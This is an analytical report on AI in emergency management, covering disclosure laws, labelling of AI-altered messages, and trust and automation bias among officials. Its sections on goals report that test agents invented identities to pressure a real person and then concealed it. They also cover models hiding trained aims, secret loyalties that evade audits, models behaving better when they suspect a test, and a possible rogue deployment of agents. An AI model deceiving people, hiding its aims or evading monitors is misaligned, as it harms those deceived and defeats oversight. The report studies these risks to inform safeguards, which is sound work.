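An older Californian rule on automatic dialling machines comes closer. According to the committee's analysis, a live person must first introduce the call, give the organisation's name and number, ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the recording, and disclose any artificial voice in it. These disclosures would tell the emergency manager most of what she needs to know. But the rule concerns prerecorded messages, and it may well not cover an agent that composes its sentences during the call.

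AB 410, the bill the committee analysed, would have required all bots to disclose that they were bots before any interaction, whatever its purpose, and to answer truthfully when asked. As introduced, it still defined a bot as an online account, so it might not have covered the phone call either. The Assembly passed the bill, but a Senate committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

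Utah's law does cover speech, but it protects consumers. Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this only if the individual clearly asks. Members of regulated occupations must disclose it without being asked when the interaction is high-risk, but only to the people receiving their services. If a nurse's AI agent reported a patient's collapse to a dispatcher, the duty would protect the patient, not the dispatcher. According to Counsel Stack's *Utah § 13-77-104* (2026), a business is safe from enforcement under these rules if its AI clearly discloses that it is AI both at the outset and throughout the interaction, so the business has a reason to disclose before anyone asks.

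Neither state's disclosure law would require a truthful answer even if the emergency manager asked whether she was talking to a human. Utah's law protects her more when she buys a generator for her own house than when somebody warns her of a flood. Counties can fix this without waiting for legislators. When a county and a dam operator exchange code words or keys, they can also agree that any AI agent will say that it is an AI in its first sentence.

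### When a person stands between the AI and the official

These laws work best when an AI system speaks to the official directly. In many emergencies, an AI changes a person's words before they reach the official, or a person passes on words that an AI wrote. A label that only mentions AI isn't much use in these cases, because the official needs to know what the AI did and whether anyone checked it.

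The Commission exempts translations and transcriptions from marking because it regards them as minor alterations that leave the meaning intact, but a translation error can change the meaning. For example, a program translating a Mandarin-speaking caller's words for a dispatcher might turn "he had a gun" into "he has a gun", because Mandarin verbs don't change with tense. A useful label would read "machine translation from Mandarin, not confirmed" and appear beside the sentence about the gun. It should also make clear that the caller is human, since a label such as "AI voice" could lead a dispatcher to suspect a hoax.

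The dispatcher probably knows that a program is translating. The officers, who would find this most useful, may not know, because they read only what the dispatcher types into the dispatch system, "man with gun". If the system had a field for marking translated calls, the officers could ask the dispatcher, on the way to the scene, to check the tense with the caller.

Suppose an AI program summarises a ten-minute call and the dispatcher forwards the summary to the fire service. The disclosure duty for direct interaction no longer applies, because a person has sent the message. The provider must still mark the summary, since the Commission treats summarising as a change of substance. But the mark only has to be machine-readable, and a fire captain won't run a detection tool on the way to a fire. A mark stored in a file's metadata is also lost when somebody copies a sentence into another program,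 and nobody can check a mark on words they hear over the radio.

A visible line such as "AI summary of the 02:14 call, not checked against the recording", with a link to the recording, would serve the captain better. If the dispatcher then listens to the call, her name can replace the warning. The line must stay in the same record as the summary, and dispatchers need a short spoken version, perhaps just "unchecked". An emergency operations centre that condenses 40 such summaries into one report should keep the warning on each unchecked fact, because readers can't tell from a single notice at the top which facts are unchecked.

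Labels also lose their value if they appear everywhere. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a notice they see constantly. If software transcribes every call in a centre, a "made with AI" label would appear on every record and would not help to tell them apart. It would be better to label whether a person has checked each record, because that would still vary.

A message that a human approved without reading is the most misleading of these cases, because it arrives with a person's name on it. Suppose the dam's agent drafts an evacuation request and the duty engineer taps "approve" after two seconds. The Commission waives disclosure for AI-written replies only if people have properly reviewed them and sent them as the main party to the conversation, and the mere possibility of a human check doesn't count. So the request should still disclose that an AI drafted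 it, but the county can't tell from the engineer's name whether she read it.

The rules for public warnings are similar. An agency that publishes AI-written text on a matter of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and check the facts. If an AI program makes a substantive change to the warning after the review, for example by cutting it to fit a text message, the exception no longer applies. This rule helps an emergency manager in a neighbouring county who relies on the published warning, but it doesn't cover private messages between the two counties.

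John Guilfoil of JGPR has written model principles for US public safety agencies that would require a human to edit, fact-check and approve all AI text before constituents see it. The principles would also forbid AI to speak to 911 callers, although the New Orleans tool already speaks to them. Like most of the laws, the principles deal with what agencies send to the public and barely cover what officials receive.

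The most useful label for the official would name the approver and what that person checked, as in "approved by the duty engineer, who has read the gauge". Here the information about what was checked is lost at approval, before anyone forwards the message. The approval software could prevent some of this loss by asking the engineer to enter the gauge reading herself. It could also record how long she had the message open, though that wouldn't prove she read it.

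### What disclosure does to trust

People who disclose that they use AI tend to be trusted less. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) compared how people judged those who disclosed AI use and those who didn't, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants (*Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

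Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss mainly to a feeling that using AI for such work isn't legitimate. Changing the wording of the disclosure didn't prevent the loss, and neither did making disclosure compulsory, which had the same effect as voluntary disclosure. A law requiring everyone to disclose would therefore not remove the loss by itself. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

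These experiments measured trust in a person or firm that used AI. They apply fairly well to a dispatcher who forwards an AI summary, but much less well to an AI agent that calls on its own behalf or for a dam operator. Nobody in the three examples above had to decide quickly whether to act on a warning, and doubting a graphic designer does far less harm than ignoring a flood warning.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared one-line and detailed disclosures of AI use in news articles. It measured trust with a questionnaire and by whether readers chose to check sources or subscribe. Only the detailed disclosures lowered trust and subscriptions. Both kinds led readers to check sources more often, and the detailed ones had the larger effect. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted details available on request.

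An official who hears a one-line disclosure and then calls back is in effect checking a source, which a county should want. However, the readers said in interviews that they checked sources mainly because the topic interested them, with trust only the second reason. They also had time to check. An experiment would settle the question for emergencies by giving working dispatchers the same true and false reports, with and without a disclosure, and recording whom they sent and how long they took.

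### Could disclosure get a true warning ignored?

If officials trust AI callers less, disclosure might lead to deaths. For example, a tired official who hears that the caller is an AI might take the call for a malfunction and not act before a dam fails. The experiments on trust give this objection to disclosure some support, but they don't show how often a loss of trust would change a decision.

Suppose a disclosure lowers the official's estimate that a report is true by a fifth, as much as clients' trust in designers fell. Trust ratings aren't probabilities, so this is only an illustration. If the official sends armed officers when the estimate is at least 20%, the disclosure changes the decision only if the estimate was between 20% and 25% beforehand. If the threshold for sending an ambulance is 1%, the range is 1% to 1.25%. Most warnings would fall outside these ranges, and the official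 would act as before.

The greater danger is that an official will dismiss every AI call without assessing it. Dispatchers in Colorado followed up automatic crash calls from ski slopes even though they knew that a machine was calling and that the alarm was probably false, which is some evidence against this fear. A county can likewise require officials to check the report when a caller discloses that it is an AI, and never to end the call because of the disclosure.

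Some loss of trust may also be justified. If an agent's warnings are wrong more often than a human engineer's, an official who knows this should believe them less. Disclosure does harm only when the official's trust falls further than the agent's record justifies. An official can't learn that record without knowing which calls came from the agent.

The usual reply to the objection is that concealment makes later warnings less credible. The evidence is more direct here. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that Schilke and Reimann found people lose even more trust in someone whose AI use is discovered later than in someone who discloses it. But the strength of this reply depends on how often the agent calls and how easily the official finds out.

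Suppose each disclosed call loses 20% of an official's trust, but once she discovers a concealed AI, every later call loses 30%. The 30% is invented, because the published summaries don't give the size of the extra loss. If she discovers the AI in half of all concealed calls, there is a 75% chance that she knows before the third call. The expected loss on that call is 0.75 × 30% = 22.5%, which is worse than disclosure. If she discovers it in only one call in ten, concealment loses less trust on each of the first 11 calls.

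A dam operator that deals with the same county for years should therefore disclose, out of self-interest, that its agent is an AI, especially if the county calls back after every alarm and soon learns who or what is calling. An operator that expects its agent to contact an official only once has much less to lose. If the agent is found out, officials may also distrust other people's honest agents and callers who need a synthetic voice to speak. That is a good reason for a legal duty to disclose, though these experiments didn't test whether distrust spreads in this way.

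The wording can also reduce the risk that the official hangs up. The agent could open with "This is an AI system calling for the dam operator, and the dam is leaking", which takes about five seconds and states the danger in the same sentence as the disclosure. It can leave out details about its sensors and software until the official asks.

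## Can an official believe what an AI system says about its goals?

An AI system that opens a call with "This is an AI system calling for the dam operator" has disclosed what it is and whom it acts for. The official may also want to know what the operator told it to do, and whether its training gave it habits that nobody intended. People use the word "goals" for whom a system acts for, what it was told to do and what habits it has, but different people know about each of these, and different records can confirm each.

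A county might buy an AI evacuation adviser from a company that also rents out buses. As a wildfire approaches, the system recommends evacuating a district of 3,000 people and hiring 40 of the company's buses. The official can't tell whether the system recommended 40 buses because the district needs them or because the company would profit.

| What "goals" can mean | In this example | Who can disclose it | What record would support the disclosure |
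|---|---|---|---|
| The interests of the principal | The county wants everyone out safely; the company also earns money from each bus | The county for its own interests, the company's managers for theirs | The contract, the price list and any commission agreements |
| The instructions for this task | A standing instruction to mention the company's buses when transport is short | The company, and the county for any instructions it added | A dated copy of the instructions and a log of every change |
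| Tendencies produced by training | A habit of recommending buses, or of agreeing with the official, that no instruction mentions | Whoever trained the model, in part; outside testers may find more | The training data, test results for the version in use, and its past recommendations |

The company's interest is the easiest to establish, because a county lawyer can find it in the contract. The county pays for the advice and should be the only party the system serves. But the company profits when the advice favours its buses, so in practice the system may serve both. Human consultants can have the same conflict of interest.

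The instructions are text that somebody can print out. The company may regard them as a trade secret, but it could let the county's lawyer read them in confidence. The log of changes also matters, because the copy has to match the instructions the system was using on the night of the fire.

The tendencies a model learns in training aren't written down anywhere. Suppose the company trained its model on past advice that its sales staff had approved, and the training rewarded advice that sold buses. The managers could truthfully say that nobody had told the model to promote the company's buses. Nobody had told the model that invented the tip in Philadelphia to make anything up, either.

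### What the system's own answer is worth

The official could simply ask the system what it wants. Suppose that 5% of such systems have a hidden aim. "I only want to help" is the answer from 99% of the systems without one and from 95% of the systems with one. After hearing it, the official should put the probability of a hidden aim at

0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 4.8%.

The answer should barely change the official's belief, because nearly every system gives it, with or without a hidden aim. These percentages are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on the 5%, because the answer multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, whatever the official believed beforehand.

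Asking is still useful because a different answer, though rare, is informative. In the same example, 5% of the systems with a hidden aim and 1% of the others give one, and hearing it raises the probability of a hidden aim from 5% to about 21%. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave models hidden behaviours and found that the models often readily disclosed them until further training taught them not to. Questioning may therefore reveal an aim, but probably not if someone has deliberately concealed it.

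A model may also be unable to describe its own tendencies accurately. Training shapes what it says about itself, as it does the rest of its text, so a developer can train a model to call itself helpful whether or not that description is accurate.

Questions with checkable answers are more useful. The official could ask whether the company earns money if the county hires these buses, and compare the answer with the contract. She could also ask for a plan that uses only the school district's buses. If that plan needs far fewer vehicles for the same people, the original plan may have included more buses than necessary, which she could not have learned from any statement about goals.

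### Agents that deceived a real person

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran one exercise 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a real person to accept a harmful change to public software. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The person refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

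Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. According to Liu and Gold, in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, Anthropic responded that the conditions were deliberately permissive and that nobody had set specific limits on internet use. That is fair, and it means the exercise can't show how often ordinary products deceive people.

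The incident matters for what an official should count as confirmation, because three messages that appear to come from different residents, all saying that a bridge is out, may come from one agent. The only clearly independent confirmations are those the official has sought herself, through contacts she already had.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) then compared what models say with what they do. They simulated the situation from just before the worst act, adding information that suggested or stated that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model carry on in some copies of the simulation and asked it about the target in others. Six of the seven models often went ahead in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the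 person was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

The models mostly answered correctly in these tests, but they didn't act on that knowledge in the middle of a long task. An evacuation adviser might similarly say in a short chat that safety comes before sales, and then favour the company's buses after an hour of planning routes and vehicles. This inference is loose, since the simulations involved cyberattacks and not advice to a county, but it suggests that even an honest answer is a poor predictor of how a system will act.

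Models also differ a great deal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 acted outside the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the exercise from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. A vendor that replaces one model with another may therefore change its product's behaviour considerably, for better or worse, without changing the product's name.

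By June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had listed 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its job) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely.

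The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is. METR picked 18 of the incidents because they were interesting, from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more than its competitors. Incidents that nobody noticed or reported are missing.

Encouragingly for a county, METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. The county's log should record what the system did, including each recommendation and the data behind it, as well as the system's reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its actions with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated, and they warn that a monitor may accept such reasoning.

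### Can an audit find a hidden aim?

Marks and colleagues tested audits in a 2025 blind exercise in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and other teams, with varying access, tried to detect those objectives. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarizes the results: tools that examine a model's internal workings could recover the objectives, but direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions.

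Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger version of this exercise. They trained 56 versions of an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty in geopolitics, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% using its best tool, which has another model write many varied opening passages for the model under investigation to continue.

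Allowing ten guesses makes the auditor look more useful than it would be in practice, because a county that received ten suspicions wouldn't know which one to believe. Every model also had something to find, so these rates don't show how often an auditor would report a problem in a system that had none. However, the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working to a fixed budget, and a team of specialists with several months might do much better.

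Using chat alone, the agent identified a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users in only 17. Deference would be dangerous in an emergency adviser, because an official who asks, "We can wait until morning, can't we?" needs a system that will disagree if she is wrong.

Even an imperfect audit is better evidence than the system's own word. The table starts from the same 5% and assumes that an audit never accuses an innocent system:

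| What the official learns | Probability of a hidden aim |
|---|---|
| The system says it only wants to help | 4.8% |
| An audit that catches 35.5% of hidden aims finds nothing | 3.3% |
| An audit that catches 58% finds nothing | 2.2% |
| An audit that catches 90% finds nothing | 0.5% |

The 90% audit is hypothetical. The other two catch rates come from planted behaviours, and a real hidden aim could be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the best tool worked much better on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it than on models that had learned it from examples.

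An aim that appears only in special circumstances is harder still to detect. Lamerton and Roger trained models to have a narrow secret loyalty to one politician. Auditors testing the models from outside could hardly tell them from normal ones. Detection improved when the auditors already knew which politician the models were trained to favour, but it remained low. An automated check of the training data did better, picking out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data. A county should therefore ask whether the auditors saw the training data or only talked to the finished system.

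The county already knows who would profit from a biased evacuation adviser, so it can test for that bias directly. Staff describe 100 past incidents to the system and, for each one, ask it to choose between two bus firms with the same prices, vehicles and distances. They give one of the firms, chosen at random each time, the vendor's name. If the name makes no difference, the system should choose the vendor about 50 times, and it would choose the vendor 65 times or more by chance in fewer than one test in 500. Lamerton and Roger used a similar comparison, replacing the favoured politician's name with others to confirm that the loyalty was to that one person.

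This test needs no access to the model's internal workings, but it would miss a bias that appears only in a real emergency. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in their replays, and they think this may be partly because the model suspected it was being evaluated. So after each real incident, the county should also compare what the system recommended with what was actually needed.

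### How well can an AI system argue for its aim?

A hidden aim does more harm if the system can persuade people to serve it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI persuaders with skilled humans in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, each person rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. Nobody told the participants which kind of persuader they had.

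The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A chat with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, while a chat with an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

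The advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants also couldn't tell when they were getting more false claims, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to how strongly they felt the persuader had made things up.

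Not all of this applies to an official. The participants were paid volunteers who typed to strangers about policies they had no power over, and the most they could lose was £1. An official has colleagues, instruments and responsibility for the result. Knowing about the issue may protect her a little, because the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about it and 7.0 among those who knew less. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points right after the chat to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that doesn't help an official who has to decide on an evacuation within the hour.

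Officials would probably also struggle to spot false claims in a fast stream of text, because that difficulty isn't specific to politics. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and an official in an emergency has even less time to check them than a volunteer at home. The county could limit the adviser to a recommendation and the three most important facts, each with its source, and leave the rest until the official asks. The official would then have few enough claims to check, although the system would still be persuasive, since the restricted AI did as well as the coached debaters.

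Laws that require an AI system to identify itself may not help much here. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. A person may trust a source less and still find its arguments convincing.

### Do honesty rules and outside audits justify some trust?

The large developers have published rules about honesty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model basically never to lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including through white lies or selective true statements that create a false impression. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should, by default, not mislead users, and should not steer them towards the model's own agenda. Both documents let a model keep a business's instructions confidential but not lie about them.

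These rules give officials some grounds for trust. A published rule lets outsiders recognise a breach, and a developer whose models are caught lying may lose customers. Outsiders are also getting better access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. For this assessment, METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies use them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). No county could carry out such an assessment, but people routinely rely on inspections by others, as when they board an aircraft. Even in AISI's permissive exercise, 112 of the 122 runs produced no unsanctioned action of this kind.

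The rules don't guarantee honest behaviour, though. The agent that invented several people ran on a model from Anthropic, whose published rules forbid deception. AISI had switched off filters against cyber misuse, but those filters are separate from the training that is supposed to make a model honest, so switching them off only partly excuses the result.

In its outside assessment, METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's willingness to report bad news about its hosts makes its work more credible, but it doesn't make the models more trustworthy.

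Developers can also search their own records. After four incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is useful evidence, and no human team could have reviewed so many transcripts, but Anthropic was using its own model to look for misconduct by its own models. An outside check on a sample of those transcripts would make the result more convincing.

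The larger problem for the county with the evacuation adviser is that all this work concerns the developer's model, while the county bought a vendor's product built on it. METR's assessment wouldn't reveal that the vendor earns a commission on buses, and Anthropic's scan wouldn't find the vendor's instruction to mention them. Under the developers' rules, a model can decline to discuss that instruction without being dishonest. If the official asks whether it has been told to recommend the vendor's services and it replies that it can't discuss its instructions, she should ask the vendor.

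Good rules and a clean audit therefore justify a modest amount of trust. They make it less likely that the model has a harmful tendency of its own, and they are a reason to prefer one product to another, but an official still needs to check the fire map. The county can get the rest of what it needs before the fire season through a contract that requires the vendor to declare what it earns from any recommendation, supply the model's instructions and version, give notice of every change, and keep the logs on a server the county controls.

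The simplest protection is to forbid the system to recommend its maker's services. It may state how many buses the district needs, but the county picks the firm from its own list. This removes much of the motive for biased advice, which is easier than detecting the bias afterwards. The company could still gain from an inflated number if it is on that list, so the official should do a rough count herself. If a quarter of the 3,000 residents have no car, 750 people need a seat, and 15 buses with 50 seats each can take them in one trip. A recommendation of 40 buses may account for a nursing home she has forgotten, or it may be inflated to benefit the company. She can send 15 buses while she checks the reason for the difference.

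## How far do people defer to AI advice under pressure, and what reduces it?

Even an AI adviser with no hidden aim will sometimes be wrong, and the official has to notice when it is. In experiments with simulated fires, aircraft and mammograms, people often didn't notice, and some gave up a correct answer because a machine gave a different one. By contrast, dispatchers in Copenhagen had software that recognised cardiac arrests better than they did, but it didn't improve their performance.

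### Measuring reliance

The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that an official follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that she rejects. Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a caller needs an ambulance, and is right in 90 of them:

| | AI is right (90 decisions) | AI is wrong (10 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Official follows the AI | 85, all correct | 9, all wrong |
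| Official rejects the AI | 5, all wrong | 1, correct |

She makes 85 + 1 = 86 correct decisions. Her over-reliance rate is 9/10, or 90%, and her under-reliance rate is 5/90, or about 6%.

If she would be right in 80 of the 100 decisions without the AI, she makes six more correct decisions with it, but she also gets some wrong that she would have got right alone. If her own mistakes are spread evenly across the 100 decisions, she would have been right alone in 72 of the 90 where the AI is right and in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. With the AI, she is right in 85 of the 90 and 1 of the 10, so she gains 13 correct decisions and loses 7.

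In general, let a be the share of decisions the AI gets right, o the over-reliance rate and u the under-reliance rate. The official's share of correct decisions is then

a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o).

With the rates in the example, the AI has to be right about 83% of the time before it helps someone who is right 80% of the time alone. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, she makes 61 correct decisions in 100, compared with 80 without it.

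The formula also shows why teaching officials simply to distrust AI can be a mistake. Suppose a course gets her to follow only 5 of the 10 wrong answers, which gives her four more correct decisions. If she also starts to reject 10 of the 90 right answers instead of 5, she loses five, leaving her with one fewer correct decision overall. This treats all mistakes as equally bad, though, and a missed cardiac arrest is much worse than a wasted ambulance trip.

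### A robot in a smoke-filled hallway

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot out of what looked like a burning building. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the purpose of the study, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* A hidden researcher steered a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

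While each volunteer was in a closed conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in by. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit.

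Volunteers followed the robot despite its earlier mistakes. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Following it to an unfamiliar exit could have been reasonable, because a building's own robot might have information that fire had blocked the front door, but this does little to explain why some followed it towards the dark room.

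In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The smoke and alarm may therefore have made the volunteers overlook the robot's record, although the studies differed in other ways. If officials behave similarly, an adviser's earlier mistake may not make them more careful during an emergency.

### Aircraft and missile strikes

In many other experiments, researchers ask people for an answer, show them advice and count how often they change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024) with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, that was correct or incorrect at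 random.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of switching was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those moderately familiar, and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge are overconfident about AI, while people with more knowledge understand its limits. An agency might therefore see more over-reliance after a short introduction to AI than before it.

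These percentages include switches to correct advice, so they don't measure over-reliance. Participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice identifications right, barely better than guessing, so accepting advice was often sensible. Harder rounds raised switching by only about three percentage points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that time pressure alone makes people defer, although no lives were at stake.

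Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. They showed participants eight images, half marked as enemies and half as civilians, for 0.65 seconds each. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot, which had said in its introduction that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

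When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in a university laboratory reversed their answers 58.3% of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67.3% of the time. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Accuracy fell because most first answers were correct, so a robot that contradicted them was usually wrong. The robot agreed in the other half of the rounds, so the loss across all rounds was about half as large.

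Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot's advice was random. A dispatcher who sends an ambulance and takes the next call may not learn whether the decision was right either. In other respects the task was unlike emergency work. Participants had no relevant training and could think for as long as they liked after the images disappeared. They also had only their memory of one image to go on, whereas a dispatcher can ask the caller another question.

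### Do trained people do better?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people of about the same age from the nine-country sample who had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the others. These estimates adjust for differences in practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

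Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't show this. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used, and the cadets three years later. Cadets are also a highly selected group. They got 77% of the practice identifications right, compared with 52% for the public, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage.

Wrong AI advice can mislead even experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very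 experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

For predicting how officials would behave, I would give this result more weight than the robot studies, because the radiologists were doing their own job. But they weren't treating patients, and they might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), another review, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice also helped greatly, while incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were without any.

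The evidence on current language models is more mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias, favouring its output even when it was wrong. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, physicians who had a chatbot's help wrote notes indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show how they would have handled a wrong one.

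Better models may make officials less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A better model can still reduce the total harm. An official who follows 9 of the 10 wrong answers a system gives in 100 decisions makes more mistakes than one who follows every answer from a system that is wrong only once in 100. But the second official will have almost no practice at catching a wrong answer.

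### Dispatchers who don't use good advice

Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested software that follows the conversation during a call and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers there recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests by themselves, according to *To explain or not to explain?* *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021) reports a randomised trial in which the software recognised more than 85% of cardiac arrests and was significantly faster than the dispatchers. But dispatchers who received its alerts recognised no more cardiac arrests than those who didn't, and were no faster.

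This trial bears more directly on emergency communications centres than any of the laboratory experiments, because it involved real dispatchers and calls. The reason the alerts didn't help is less clear. Dispatchers may have ignored correct alerts, or the alerts may have come mostly in cases they would have recognised anyway.

Dispatchers may also have had good reason to be sceptical. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls examined concerned a cardiac arrest. If the software caught 85% of these and wrongly flagged 2% of the other calls, it would have raised about 940 true alerts and 3,360 false ones, so only about 22% of its alerts would have been correct. The 2% is invented, but it shows how dispatchers can learn to expect most alerts to be wrong even when the software outperforms them. Chest compressions may be worth starting even if there is only a 22% chance that the alert is correct, so the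 centre should give dispatchers a rule for such alerts instead of leaving them to judge by how often the software seems to be right.

Ignoring correct output from a machine can lead to many deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the US warship *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and shot the plane down. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) draws on workshops with American emergency managers and reports that most remain cautious about AI, although it does not measure how they respond to advice.

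Kahn and colleagues also report that both the cadets and the public rejected correct advice far more often than they followed incorrect advice. I doubt this comparison means much. The paper counts advice as followed only if the person switched to it, and its 516 cadet rounds are about as many as all the easy rounds in which the cadets had AI advice. A cadet whose first answer was correct and matched the AI's advice therefore seems to count as having rejected that advice.

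How far people defer probably also depends on the kind of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often discounted a robot's advice because they didn't think a computer could understand morality. An evacuation raises both factual and moral questions, so an official might accept an AI's forecast of where a fire will spread but reject its view on whether to risk moving frail patients. Wargames with language models raise the same issue for heads of government.

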